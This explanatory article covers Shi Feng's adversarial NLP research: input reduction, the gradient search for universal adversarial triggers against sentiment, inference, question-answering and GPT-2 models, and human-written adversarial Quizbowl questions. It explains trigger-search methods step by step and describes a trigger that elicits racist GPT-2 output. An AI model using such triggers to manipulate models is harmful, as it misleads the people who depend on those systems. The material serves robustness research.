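# Shi Feng's work in adversarial NLP: universal triggers and human adversaries

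## Who is Shi Feng, and what had he shown about brittle models before 2019?

Adversarial natural language processing (NLP) is the study of inputs that make language software fail. Some researchers build such inputs to learn what an attacker could do. Others build them to find out what a model has learned, because a model can score well on a test through habits that have little to do with reading. An accurate model is called brittle if it fails after changes that would not mislead a person. Shi Feng, a computer scientist, studied brittleness as a doctoral student at the University of Maryland and coauthored two papers on it that appeared in 2019. One showed that a short fixed phrase can make a model commit the same error on almost any input. For the other, trivia writers composed questions that people could answer but machines could not. Both rely on a technique that Feng had used in a 2018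 paper, on which he was first author.

Feng was a doctoral student of Jordan Boyd-Graber from 2017 to 2021. He then held postdoctoral posts with Chenhao Tan at the University of Chicago and with Sam Bowman and He He at New York University. He became an assistant professor at George Washington University in the fall of 2024, and now works on how people can oversee AI systems that may be more capable than they are. In *New Research Aims to Curb Deception in AI Systems* (2026), the university announced $820,000 from Coefficient Giving for his lab to study when and how models learn to mislead their supervisors. The notice for his November 2024 talk at George Mason University describes his oversight research as an extension of his earlier work, including his work on interpretability and adversarial robustness.

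Eric Wallace, who began working with Boyd-Graber as an undergraduate, is first author of both 2019 papers. Feng is second of five authors on *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, by Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), and third of five on *Trick Me If You Can*, by Wallace, Rodriguez and colleagues (2018), which was published in a journal in 2019. The acknowledgements in both papers do not show who did what, so no particular idea in them can be credited to Feng alone.

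### Terms and tasks

A language model does arithmetic, so software must first turn text into numbers. The software splits the text into tokens, which may be words, parts of words or single characters, and replaces each token with an embedding, a list of numbers (commonly 300 per word at the time) that represents it. The model combines the embeddings through many layers of arithmetic and produces a probability for each possible answer. The answer with the highest probability is the model's prediction, and that probability is its confidence.

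The gradient of that probability with respect to one embedding is another list of numbers, of the same length. Each entry is the rate at which the probability changes as the matching number in the embedding increases slightly. A single backward pass through the model computes the gradients for every token. This requires white-box access, meaning access to the model's internal values. Someone with black-box access can only submit text and see the output.

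Two tasks recur in Feng's papers of this period. The Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus, or SNLI, contains 570,152 pairs of sentences. Given the first sentence (the premise), a model must decide whether the second (the hypothesis) follows from it, contradicts it or does neither; the three labels are entailment, contradiction and neutral. To build the corpus, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, showed online workers the caption of a photograph, without the photograph, and asked for three new captions: one definitely true, one that might be true and one definitely false. For "Two dogs are running through a field", their instructions suggested "There are animals outdoors" as a true caption and "The pets are sitting on a couch" as a false one. (Bowman is the researcher with whom Feng later worked in New York.)

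The Stanford Question Answering Dataset, or *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), tests reading comprehension with 107,785 questions that online workers wrote about paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles. Every answer is a stretch of words in the paragraph, so a model must mark where the answer begins and ends. For example, one paragraph explains that precipitation is water vapor that condenses and falls under gravity, and the answer to "What causes precipitation to fall?" is "gravity".

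SQuAD answers can earn partial credit through F1, a score that combines the share of predicted words that are correct with the share of correct words that the model predicted. If the reference answer is "movement of the monsoon trough" and a model selects only "monsoon trough", both predicted words are correct, but they cover half of the reference because the scoring ignores "the". F1 is then about 67 out of 100. Rajpurkar and colleagues put human performance at 86.8 by scoring one worker's answers against those of the others.

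### How much does a word matter?

The 2018 paper began as a question about explanations. A popular way to explain a model's prediction was, and is, a heat map that colors each word of the input by its importance. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, defined importance as the fall in confidence when the word is removed. Write x for the sentence, x₋ᵢ for the same sentence without its i-th word, and f(y | x) for the probability of the model's original prediction y. The importance of word i is then

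g(xᵢ | x) = f(y | x) − f(y | x₋ᵢ)

If deleting a word cuts the confidence from 0.9 to 0.6, the word scores 0.3. If the confidence goes up, the score is negative.

Measuring this directly means running the model again for every word in the sentence. Gradients offer a shortcut. Treat the removal of a word as the replacement of its embedding e by a list of zeros, and assume that the probability changes at a constant rate on the way there. The loss of confidence is then the rate of change times the distance, summed over all the numbers in the embedding, which is the dot product of the embedding and the gradient:

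importance of word i ≈ eᵢ · ∇f

Here ∇f is the gradient of the probability with respect to eᵢ. For example, if a toy embedding is (2, −1) and its gradient is (0.1, 0.05), the estimate is 2 × 0.1 − 1 × 0.05 = 0.15, a predicted fall of 15 percentage points. One forward and one backward run now score every word in the sentence. A neural network's output does not change at a constant rate, so the estimate could in principle be badly wrong, but Feng and colleagues found that it selected the same words for removal as an exhaustive search did.

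### Deleting the words that do not matter

People who use heat maps look at the words with high scores, but Feng and colleagues studied the effect of deleting the words with low scores. Their procedure, input reduction, scores the words, deletes the least important one, checks that the prediction has not changed, and repeats this on the shorter input until a further deletion would change the prediction. To find the shortest possible inputs, they added a beam search, which pursues up to five promising deletions in parallel instead of always deleting the word with the lowest score. If the heat map is right, the remaining words should be the ones the prediction depended on.

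They ran this on SQuAD, SNLI and VQA, a set of questions about photographs. They shortened only the question or hypothesis and left the paragraph, premise or image unchanged.

The reduced inputs were mostly nonsense. One SQuAD paragraph describes how John Jacob Astor IV gave Nikola Tesla $100,000 to develop a lighting system and how Tesla spent it on his Colorado Springs experiments. Asked "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", the model correctly marked "Colorado Springs experiments" with a confidence of 0.78. When input reduction cut the question down to "did", the model marked the same answer and its confidence rose to 0.91. In an SNLI example, input reduction cut the hypothesis "Two man is dancing on the street" down to "dancing". The model still labeled it a contradiction, even though the premise describes a man and woman dancing in the street, and its confidence fell from 0.977 to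 0.706.

The rise in confidence in the Tesla example makes the argument look somewhat stronger than it is. Across the validation sets, confidence fell slightly on SQuAD and SNLI and rose only on VQA. The lengths of the reduced inputs are stronger evidence. The average reduced question in SQuAD had 2.27 words, and the average reduced hypothesis in SNLI had 1.50.

In a longer example, a paragraph about the Super Bowl states that the Panthers practiced at San Jose State and the Broncos at Stanford University, and the question is "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" The first word removed was "Broncos", which the gradient ranked as the least important in the question, though without it nobody could tell which team the question was about. The model kept answering "Stanford University" with about 0.9 confidence through several more deletions, down to "Where did practice Super?"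 Its confidence dropped to between 0.4 and 0.5 only when "Where" was removed too. That pattern would fit a model that picked out a place name without relying much on which team practiced there.

Most earlier adversarial examples made a tiny change to the input that caused a large change in the output. Here, the output stayed the same even though the input had lost its meaning.

### Could people have answered?

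A reduced question might look like nonsense but still contain enough of a hint for a reader who has the paragraph to answer it. To check, Feng and colleagues took 200 examples per task that the model had answered correctly in both full and reduced form. They gave the full versions to one group of online workers and the reduced versions to another. In a separate test, workers saw the original example with two shortened versions, one from input reduction and one with words deleted at random, and picked the shortened version they preferred.

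| Task | People's score, full input | People's score, reduced input | Preferred the reduced input to a random one |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (F1) | 80.58 | 31.72 | 53.70% |
| SNLI, entailment | 76.40% | 27.66% | 42.31% |
| SNLI, neutral | 55.40% | 52.66% | 50.64% |
| SNLI, contradiction | 76.20% | 60.60% | 49.87% |
| VQA | 76.11% | 40.60% | 61.60% |

The SQuAD and VQA results support the paper's claim well. The SNLI results are more mixed, since people's accuracy hardly changed on neutral pairs and fell by only about 16 points on contradictions. "Neutral" is a natural label for a one-word hypothesis that asserts nothing, so workers may have been right for reasons unrelated to the remaining word. The preference test is harder to dismiss, because outside VQA people found the words kept by the gradient method about as sensible as words kept at random.

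### Why the models stayed confident

Feng and colleagues attributed the problem mainly to overconfidence. The standard training objective, maximum likelihood, rewards a model for placing high probability on the correct label of each training example. Those examples are all real questions and sentences, so nothing in training lowers the model's confidence on fragments. In the University of Maryland press release *New Method Peeks Inside the “Black Box” of Artificial Intelligence*, Boyd-Graber said, "The models don't know that they should be confused by these examples."

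Ordinary overfitting, in which a model trained for too long becomes too sure of itself, does not seem to explain these results. Feng and his co-authors repeated input reduction on copies of the SQuAD model saved after each pass through the training data, and the early copies behaved much like the final one. They also argued that the usual correction for overconfidence would not help, because it rescales all of a model's confidence values together and so leaves its confidence in the fragments as high as before relative to everything else.

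A rival explanation is that SNLI contains dataset artifacts, which other researchers had already found. These are accidental patterns that let a model guess the label from the hypothesis without reading the premise. If "dancing" happened to go with one label in the training set, a model could pick that label from "dancing" alone. Feng and colleagues acknowledged the artifacts but held that poor estimates of uncertainty were the main cause. One of their own results leaves room for doubt about this. A second model with a different design gave the same prediction as the first on 81.3% of 150 reduced SNLI inputs. The models might have agreed because they shared a training objective, or because they had picked up the same accidental patterns.

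The heat map for a full sentence can look reasonable even when reduction ends in gibberish. Overconfidence also does not explain this, and the authors pointed instead to the importance scores, which can shift sharply after a single deletion. In a question about which company won a free advertisement in a QuickBooks contest, "advertisement" was the most important word at the second step and the least important at the third, after one other word was removed. A heat map describes the model's behavior on one exact input and may be a poor guide to its behavior on an input one word shorter.

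### A partial repair

If training never taught the models to be unsure, further training might. The authors generated reduced versions of all the training examples and went on training each model with two goals: high probability for the correct label on regular examples, and high entropy on the reduced ones. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible answers, and it is highest when all of them are equally likely. In symbols, the models were to maximize

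Σ log f(y | x) + λ Σ H(f(y | x̃))

where the first sum runs over the regular examples, the second over the reduced examples x̃, H is the entropy, and λ is a small weight (0.001 for SQuAD and SNLI).

Accuracy on regular examples barely changed, going from 77.41 to 78.03 on SQuAD. Input reduction now stopped earlier, and the mean length of a reduced SQuAD question rose from 2.27 to 4.97 words. The Tesla question shrank only to "spend Astor money on ?", with a confidence of 0.52. People given the new reduced SQuAD questions scored 51.61, up from 31.72 but far below the 80.58 they scored on full questions. The gains on SNLI were small, and people did slightly worse than before on neutral pairs. Training on randomly shortened inputs of the same lengths brought no improvement, which suggests that the choice of deleted words mattered.

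These results describe models from 2018. The SQuAD and SNLI systems were small networks, each trained for a single task on top of ready-made word embeddings, and the numbers do not carry over to the large general-purpose language models that came later. Feng and his coauthors also reported similar behavior in sentiment analysis and in Quizbowl, the trivia competition that the question writers for *Trick Me If You Can* came from.

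Researchers kept using the gradient calculation after they had moved on from those models. In the triggers paper, Wallace and colleagues used gradients to choose words to add to an input, whereas Feng had used them to choose words to delete. In *Trick Me If You Can*, Wallace and colleagues showed gradient-based importance scores to people who were trying to write questions that a model would get wrong. Both uses depend on what the Broncos example had shown, that gradients can identify the words a model relies on and that these may not be the words a person would rely on.

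## How can one short phrase make a model fail on almost any input?

Most adversarial examples for text work on only one input. Someone who wants a model to misjudge movie reviews must search for a new change to each review. A universal adversarial trigger is a fixed sequence of tokens that pushes a model towards a chosen output whatever input it is attached to. Wallace and colleagues took the idea from computer vision, where researchers had found single patterns that make models misclassify most images.

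They looked for triggers in text for two reasons. The first was security, because whoever finds a trigger can pass it on to people who have no access to the model and no technical skill. For example, a propagandist might attach one to a fake news article so that a detector labels it legitimate. The second was to analyze what the model has learned. An error on one review may come from a quirk of that review, but if the same phrase causes errors on hundreds of reviews, the cause is probably something general that the model has learned.

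### The objective

Write t for an input text, t_adv for the trigger, f for the model and ỹ for the label the attacker wants. The loss, L, is a penalty that shrinks as the model gives more probability to ỹ. For a classifier it is the negative logarithm of that probability, so a probability of 0.9 costs about 0.1 and a probability of 0.1 costs about 2.3. The attacker looks for

arg min over t_adv of E_{t∼T} [ L(ỹ, f(t_adv; t)) ]

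where f(t_adv; t) is the model's output when the trigger stands in front of the text, and E is the average over all inputs from the dataset T. An ordinary attack minimizes the same loss for a single t. Because of the average, a trigger does well only if it works on many inputs, though nothing guarantees that it works on every one. The model itself stays unchanged throughout.

### The search, step by step

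With a vocabulary of 20,000 words there are 8 trillion possible three-word triggers, far too many to try. Wallace and colleagues therefore built on *HotFlip* (2017), a white-box method that uses gradients to choose which token to swap for another. To make a sentiment classifier call positive reviews negative, their search runs as follows:

1. Put "the the the" in front of every review in a batch of positive reviews.
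2. Compute the loss for the label "negative", and average its gradient with respect to each trigger word's embedding over the batch.
3. Score every word in the vocabulary as a replacement for the current word: score = (e_new − e_old) · ∇L.
4. Insert each of the 20 words with the lowest scores, run the model, and keep the one that gives the lowest real loss on the batch.
5. Move to the next position, and repeat with new batches until the trigger settles.

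The score is the predicted change in the loss, so the lowest score is best. It uses the same straight-line approximation as Feng's importance score, but with another word's embedding in place of the list of zeros.

Suppose each embedding has two numbers, the current word's embedding is (0, 0), and the averaged gradient is (1, −2). A candidate at (1, 1) scores 1 × 1 + 1 × (−2) = −1, one at (−1, 1) scores −1 − 2 = −3, and one at (2, 0) scores 2. The search tries the candidate at (−1, 1) first. The real loss may not fall by 3, because the score only estimates the change. If the candidate at (1, 1) gave a lower real loss, the search would keep that one instead.

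This check against the real loss greatly improved the attack. Beam search, which keeps several partly built triggers at each step, made little difference for classifiers but helped substantially on SQuAD, where the authors kept five. Searches restarted from random words ended at similar losses, so the published triggers are probably a few of many that work.

### Movie reviews

The percentages below describe only the models in the 2019 experiments, which, like those in Feng's 2018 paper, are now outdated. Similar triggers still work on much newer systems. In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) found that adding short, irrelevant text to math problems can lead reasoning models to wrong answers.

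Wallace and colleagues tested a sentiment model on movie-review sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. They kept words on a published list of sentiment terms out of the triggers, since otherwise the search could put "amazing" in front of a negative review. The search found "zoning tapping fiennes", which cut the model's accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%, and "comedy comedy blutarsky", which cut its accuracy on negative reviews from 86.6% to 23.6%. Random guessing would score 50%. Longer triggers reduced accuracy more. On positive reviews, a one-word trigger cut it to 46% and a ten-word trigger cut it to 13%.

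A second classifier used ELMo, which computes each word's embedding from its context, so there was no fixed list of word embeddings to search. The authors searched over characters instead, and the four-character string "u^{b" lowered accuracy on positive reviews from 89.1% to 51.5%.

The ban on sentiment words is important for interpreting these results. Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, reran the search on the same data (this Feng is Alexander Feng, not Shi Feng) and found "sucks lifeless lifeless", which lowered accuracy on positive reviews from 91.0% to 8.6%. But "pointless sooooo lifeless", the best of a random sample of words, lowered it to 11.3%. Using the gradient therefore adds little when negative sentiment words are allowed, and a model that calls a text negative because it opens with "pointless" is hardly making a mistake.

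The same doubt applies to attempts to make triggers less conspicuous. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* also describes a search for grammatical phrases, which reduced accuracy to as little as 4%. But a person who read one of these phrases, "irredeemably disgusting garbage", in front of a review might also conclude that the reviewer hated the film. Nonsense such as "zoning tapping fiennes" is easier to spot but makes a cleaner test, because it expresses no opinion.

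### One word against SNLI

The attack on natural language inference adds a single word to the front of the hypothesis. The search for these words used the averaged gradients of two models, ESIM and the Decomposable Attention model (DA). A third model, a version of DA with ELMo embeddings, was kept out of the search to test whether the words would transfer to it. The table gives accuracy in percent for a few of the words.

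| Correct label | Word added | ESIM | DA | DA with ELMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | none | 89.49 | 89.46 | 90.88 |
| Entailment | nobody | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| Entailment | championship | 0.83 | 0.06 | 0.77 |
| Neutral | none | 84.62 | 79.71 | 83.04 |
| Neutral | nobody | 0.53 | 8.45 | 13.61 |
| Contradiction | none | 86.31 | 84.80 | 85.17 |
| Contradiction | joyously | 73.31 | 70.93 | 60.67 |

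With "nobody" in front, the DA model labeled 99.43% of the entailment examples as contradictions. With "championship" in front, it labeled 98.40% of them as neutral. The model that the search did not use did about as badly on entailment examples as the two that it did. Accuracy fell far less on contradiction examples, where the five best words lowered it by only about 8, 18 and 19 points on average for the three models.

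One objection is that "nobody" changes what the sentence means. Atanasova, Wright and Augenstein (2020) raised this objection in *Generating Label Cohesive and Well-Formed Adversarial Claims*, after running the same kind of search on a fact-checking model, which decides whether evidence supports or refutes a claim. Of the 18 strongest triggers, 8 were negations such as "nothing" and "nobody". Adding "none" to the front of a claim may mean that the evidence really does refute it, in which case the model is right. When they made the search also preserve the claim's meaning, as judged by a second model, only 1 of the 18 was a negation, and the attack became much weaker. On supported claims, the original triggers aimed at "refuted" cut the fact-checker's score from 0.94 to 0.06 out of 1, while the new ones cut it only to 0.70.

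This probably accounts for part of the result with "nobody", but other words lowered accuracy as much without negating anything. In *MINIMAL*, Singla, Parekh and colleagues (2021) repeated the SNLI attack and found that putting "cats", "monkeys" or "zebras" in front of a sentence left two models below 1% accuracy on entailment.

### Clues that the question writers left behind

The better explanation is how people wrote SNLI. Workers had to write many captions quickly, and they fell into habits that made the labels easier to guess. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone, and it predicted the correct label for 67% of the test set. Always choosing the most common label would have scored 34%.

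Workers often wrote false captions by adding a negation or by describing people as asleep, which contradicts nearly any activity. Many of the photographs showed dogs, and "cat" became a sign of contradiction. For true captions, workers replaced specific words with general ones ("animal" for "dog"). For captions that might be true, they added a purpose or a detail such as "tall" or "sad". Some of these habits may have come from the instructions, whose sample answers included "animals" and "outdoors".

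To find such words, Gururangan and colleagues used pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) · p(label)) ]

If a third of all hypotheses are contradictions, but 90% of the hypotheses containing a certain word are, the ratio is 2.7 and the PMI is about 1. An unrelated word has a PMI of 0. They added 100 to each count so that the ranking would favor strong, well-supported associations over chance associations among rare words.

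Wallace and colleagues ranked the vocabulary in the same way and checked where their triggers fell. "Nobody" had the highest PMI with contradiction of any word in the dataset, and most of the other successful triggers ranked near the top for their target label. They then took words straight from the ranking instead of searching for triggers. The DA model's accuracy on entailment fell to 2.26% with "no", 1.45% with "tv" and 3.77% with "naked". "Tv" and "naked" are not negations, which also weakens the objection about meaning.

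Singla and colleagues reached a similar result with a trained model but no data. They used gradients to build texts that the model assigned to each label with high confidence, then searched for triggers on those texts instead of real examples. The triggers worked about as well as ones found with 9,000 real examples, and "nobody" was again among them. An attacker can thus find these words in either the dataset or a model trained on it. The SNLI triggers are therefore mainly evidence about the data, though the models relied on the clues in it so heavily that one word outweighed the rest of the sentence.

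It is less clear why contradictions resisted. Wallace and colleagues suspected another shortcut, in which models predict entailment when the hypothesis repeats many of the premise's words. A trigger is fixed before the premise is known, so it cannot repeat the premise's words and exploit that shortcut to turn a contradiction into an entailment. Singla and colleagues proposed instead that contradiction is the more robust class because it has fewer artifacts. But the words their method built for each label had similar average PMI percentiles (68 for contradiction, 69 for neutral and 71 for entailment), which gives this explanation little support.

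The artifacts have lasted longer than the models. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) still lists "nobody", "no" and "never" among the strongest cues for contradiction in SNLI. Replacing the human writers with a language model may not help much. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025), a classifier that had seen only SNLI hypotheses was right on 72% of SNLI and 88% of a similar dataset written by GPT-4.

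### Planting an answer in SQuAD

To attack a SQuAD model, Wallace and colleagues inserted a chosen answer into the paragraph and surrounded it with words meant to make the model select it. They fixed one answer for each type of question: "donald trump" for "who", "january 2014" for "when", "new york" for "where" and "to kill american people" for "why". They searched for the surrounding words on 2,000 held-out training examples, placed the resulting phrase at the front of every paragraph in the development set, and counted a success only if the model selected exactly the planted answer.

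On the targeted model, BiDAF, the triggers succeeded on 31.6% of "why" questions, 44.0% of "when", 46.7% of "where" and 48.3% of "who". The words surrounding the target answer also worked with a different answer. Replacing "new york" with "los angeles" and leaving the rest unchanged made the trigger work slightly better.

The triggers transferred unevenly to three other models, with success rates from 4.2% to 49.7%. Transfer mostly improved when the authors ran the search on two copies of BiDAF at once, which suggests that the original triggers partly exploited peculiarities of one trained network.

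The paper's abstract gives a much higher figure, 72% of "why" questions, but that is for an ELMo-based version of BiDAF rather than the original model. The original "why" trigger fooled this second model 49.7% of the time. The researchers then removed tokens from the trigger and tested each shorter version on the second model. The best one, "why how because to kill american people", reached 72.9%. This search used no gradients from the second model, but it did require repeated queries, and the figure is the best of several attempts on only 155 "why" questions.

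### Why the planted answer wins

Attempts to find a cause in the data were less successful here. The authors counted which words tend to appear within four tokens of the correct answer for each type of question. "Because" ranked highest for "why" questions, and it is in the "why" trigger. But "how" is in a "who" trigger even though it never appears just before the answer to a "who" question. The authors also built 20 triggers per question type at random from the ten most strongly associated words and kept the best. The table compares the success rates on BiDAF, in percent, of this trigger, the planted answer alone, and the trigger found by the search.

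| Question | Planted answer alone | With associated words | With words from the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why | 0.6 | 0.0 | 31.6 |
| Who | 13.8 | 25.5 | 48.3 |
| When | 28.6 | 29.1 | 44.0 |
| Where | 16.9 | 19.9 | 46.7 |

Word associations help noticeably on "who" questions but hardly at all on other questions. Word order also matters, at least for "why" questions, where shuffling the surrounding words cut the average success rate from 31.6% to 1.7%.

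The authors learned more by testing how much the models rely on question words. They cut every question down to its question word, so that "when was the battle?" became "when?", and applied the triggers again. The success rate rose to 100% for "who", "when" and "where" and to 96% for "why". BiDAF seems to select text of the right type (a person, a date, a place), and the trigger supplies a strong candidate. The other words in a full question steer the model back towards the real answer, and the trigger fails more than half the time.

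BiDAF does more than match answer types. In *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?*, the study that inspired the test, Sugawara, Inui and colleagues (2018) gave BiDAF only the first word of each SQuAD question. It found the exact answer 7.0% of the time, compared with 67.9% with the full question. Type matching is the model's behavior, but the data can reinforce it. In one of their examples, the question begins with "when" and the paragraph contains only one date, so a model can answer correctly without reading further.

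### A trigger for GPT-2

GPT-2 was a general language model that continued whatever text it received. An attacker cannot force one exact continuation after every possible input, so Wallace and colleagues tried to elicit racist content in general. They wrote thirty racist statements and searched for six tokens that made those statements more likely. For each statement, they minimized the sum of log(1 − p) over its tokens, where p is the probability the model gives each token. This sum falls as p rises.

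The result was a nonsensical string with one meaningful word, the name of a racial group. The authors generated 100 continuations from the smallest GPT-2 (117 million parameters) and judged 63 of them explicitly racist. The same string produced explicit racism in 58% of samples from a version with 345 million parameters. When the prompt was only the group's name, the rate was 2%.

These counts are less rigorous than the ones for classifiers. The researchers labeled the samples themselves and acknowledged that such judgments are subjective. Their four categories for the smaller model add up to 110%, so either the categories overlap or one figure is wrong. They also generated the 100 samples from the trigger alone, so only a few printed examples support the claim that it works in front of a user's harmless text.

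Wallace and colleagues could not explain why this string worked, and later explanations have been tentative. In *The Earth Is Flat and the Sun Is Not a Star*, Heidenreich and Williams generated 50 triggers for each of several positions on four topics and found that success depended heavily on the topic. Triggers meant to make GPT-2 support a position succeeded 88% of the time on average for vaccine safety, but 17% for a flat Earth. Heidenreich and Williams left open whether the cause was the training data, the model or both.

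Subhash, Bialas and colleagues (2023), in *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?*, suggested that GPT-2 represents a nonsense trigger much as it represents the text the attacker was aiming for. They averaged the numbers in the model's last layer for each sentence, compressed them to fewer dimensions, and found the racist trigger close to racist sentences and farther from friendly sentences about the same groups. They cautioned that the compressed data may be incomplete. Two other triggers, one promoting a flat Earth and one opposing vaccination, fit the idea less well. Both also lay close to sentences that took the opposite side, so in these cases the method may have picked up the topic more than the opinion.

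## What happens when people can see why a model gives its answer?

An automatic search can find three words that flip a sentiment classifier's prediction, but it cannot easily rewrite a whole paragraph and keep its meaning. *Trick Me If You Can* reports that only 3% of one paraphrasing program's rewrites of trivia questions were valid. Wallace and colleagues therefore had people write the questions, a method they called adversarial writing. The writers watched a model's answers as they worked and tried to compose questions that it would get wrong but people could still answer. They could also see which words had led the model to its answer.

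### A game that rewards early answers

Quizbowl is a trivia competition for school and university teams. A moderator reads a paragraph-long question, and any player who knows the answer can interrupt by pressing a buzzer. The clues go from hard to easy, so the most knowledgeable player should buzz first. One question about *Madama Butterfly* opens with the aria "Un Bel Di" and ends by asking for the Puccini opera about an American lieutenant and Cio-Cio San.

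That order does not suit machines. Few people have memorized every aria, but a simple program can store them all and answer as soon as a question mentions "Un Bel Di". The word "martensite" appears only in questions about steel, so a program that has learned this association can answer from that word alone.

Researchers still use the game, partly because it penalizes overconfidence. *Task-Specific Multimodal Question Answering Agents via Confidence Calibration and Incremental Reasoning* (Das and Provath, 2026) uses a scoring rule for a recent competition in which a wrong buzz loses half as many points as a right one earns, so buzzing gains points on average when the chance of being right exceeds one third. Das and Provath required a stated confidence of at least 90% before their system buzzed. It had the highest overall score in the competition, but only 72.5% of its buzzes were correct.

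### Writing against a live opponent

The writers in *Trick Me If You Can* wrote questions against one of two systems. One was a retrieval system, a search engine that matches the words of a question against stored text. The other was a neural network that processes the words in sequence and picks an answer from a fixed list. Everyone wrote against the retrieval system in the first round and against either system in the second.

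As a writer typed, the screen showed the model's top five guesses, the point in the question where it first had the right answer, and the question with the influential words highlighted. For the neural network, the highlights came from the gradient-based importance score in Feng's 2018 paper. For the search engine, they marked the words that had produced the match. Writers tried to make the model answer wrongly or at least later. If they could not, they could submit the question anyway.

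Wallace and colleagues illustrated the process with a question about Johannes Brahms. The first draft begins "Karl Ferdinand Pohl showed this composer some pieces", and the model answers correctly by the word "composer". Pohl's name appears on Brahms's Wikipedia page, so the writer replaces it with his job, archivist of the Vienna Musikverein, and adds that he gave the composer a theme called "Chorale St. Antoni". After these changes, the model incorrectly guesses Chopin.

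Next, the writer adds that the composer turned the theme into "Variations on a Theme by Haydn" during a summer in Tutzing. The title leads the model to answer Brahms again. The writer then gives the title in German, "Variationen über ein Thema von Haydn", and the model fails. A player who knows the piece would probably recognize the title in either language.

### Hard for machines, ordinary for people

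The project collected 1,213 questions from 115 writers, 807 of them written against the search engine and 406 against the neural network. Writers whose questions were read at live matches won prizes.

To check that people could answer the new questions, Wallace and colleagues mixed 60 of them with 60 from a high school national championship and read them to intermediate and expert players. The players answered 89.7% of the new questions correctly and 84.2% of the standard ones, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.16). They buzzed earlier on the new questions, with 41.6% of the question left, compared with 28.3% on the standard ones (p = 0.0047). The test covered only about 5% of the collection, but players at a later event also found the new questions about as difficult as normal ones.

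The models did much worse. One of the neural networks tested averages the embeddings of a question's words. The writers never targeted it, but its accuracy in the first round still fell from 54.1% on regular questions to 32.4% on the new ones. The gap between the two sets was widest in the middle third of a question, where most buzzes occur. The models failed on the earliest clues in both sets.

In 2017, the best Quizbowl system, built by Studio Ousia, beat a team of experts 475 to 200 on ordinary questions. Wallace and colleagues later matched it against a team of comparable strength on 40 questions written to stump the search engine, and the people won 300 to 30. This was a single short match with different players, but luck is unlikely to explain such a large change. At a larger event, seven teams played against models on more than 400 questions written to stump the neural network. The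 teams ranged from high school players to national champions, and all of them won, a few only narrowly.

### Why one set of questions fooled everything

Questions written against the search engine lowered the accuracy of every model, while those written against the neural network hurt the neural models but had little effect on the search engine.

Names explain part of this. To beat a search engine, a writer has to remove the words that best identify the answer, and those are usually names of people and places. On average, 46% of the names in regular questions also appeared in training questions with the same answer, compared with 35% in questions aimed at the search engine and 44% in those aimed at the neural network. Fewer familiar names means fewer clues for every model. A change of phrasing that left the names in place could mislead the neural network, but the search engine could still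 find the names.

An unfamiliar clue could also stop the network from responding to a familiar one. On a question about Tiananmen Square, the network buzzed correctly at "World Economic Herald", but it no longer did after the writer added a clue about "the history of shaving" (a joking name for a poster that runs from the bearded Marx to the clean-shaven Mao). The search engine, by contrast, mostly ignores clues it cannot match.

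Wallace and colleagues also read the edit logs of 100 random questions to see what had made them hard. The percentages for the different reasons add up to more than 100% because a question can be hard for several reasons.

| Cause | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 38% | A familiar clue in new words |
| Novel clue | 26% | A critic's praise for the accurate price of eggs in *The Little Foxes* |
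| Multi-step reasoning | 25% | The man whose memorial was the site of the "I Have a Dream" speech (Lincoln) |
| Combining known clues | 15% | A man who died at the Battle of the Thames (Tecumseh) |
| Misleading answer type | 7% | A president introduced through a film appearance (Bill Clinton) |
| Logic or arithmetic | 5% | The number of Spartans at Thermopylae plus 150 (450) |

Paraphrases are good evidence of brittleness, since the model had seen the fact but missed it when it was reworded. Novel clues are more doubtful evidence, because a model that fails on one may only lack the knowledge, just as a person who has never read about the eggs in *The Little Foxes* couldn't use that clue. The Tiananmen case is different because the added clue made the network lose an answer it had already found. The 26% therefore mixes brittleness with ignorance, and Wallace and colleagues did not separate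 them.

### Did the highlights help?

The edit logs contain some clear successes. In a question about conic sections, the interface highlighted "ellipse" and "parabola". The writer replaced them with a formula, and the search engine changed its answer to "sphere". But another writer, working against the neural network, followed the highlights through repeated edits and gave up without fooling it.

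In interviews, several writers said the interface was most useful for exposing "stock" clues, which recur from question to question. One had used Kraków becoming a free city as a clue for the Congress of Vienna without realizing how common the clue was, and the model recognized it at once.

This evidence is weaker than the evidence that the questions were hard. Wallace and colleagues describe no control group that wrote without highlights. The writers also saw the model's guesses, and could have found its weak points by trial and error from those alone. Liu (2024), in *A novel interface for adversarial trivia question-writing*, later added more aids to the interface, such as a display of similar past questions, but tested it on only ten of Liu's own questions.

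A controlled experiment on a different task gives some reason for doubt. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) asked online workers to edit hotel reviews so that a detector of fake reviews became less confident. When the detector was a simple model that adds up a weight for each word, workers who saw the weights during their training did better than those who saw no explanation. When it was BERT, a much larger neural network, popular explanations of individual predictions gave no advantage. Workers did benefit from seeing the overall word weights of a simple model that imitated BERT.

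That fits what the Quizbowl writers reported. A stock clue is a general fact about the training data, so it is more like an overall word weight than a heat map of one sentence. But the workers were not trivia experts and were not writing questions, so the experiment cannot show whether the highlights helped in *Trick Me If You Can*.

People may also use explanations to decide whether to trust a model. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) held Quizbowl tournaments in which 23 experienced players had AI teammates. The researchers used adversarially written questions and cited *Trick Me If You Can* for the method. On some questions, the players first agreed on an answer and then saw two AI answers, each with a confidence score and a written explanation. Explanations that cited specific clues helped players abandon wrong answers 12% more often. When people and AI disagreed,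 relying on the confidence scores to choose the right answer worked little better than chance.

### Does training on such questions make models sturdier?

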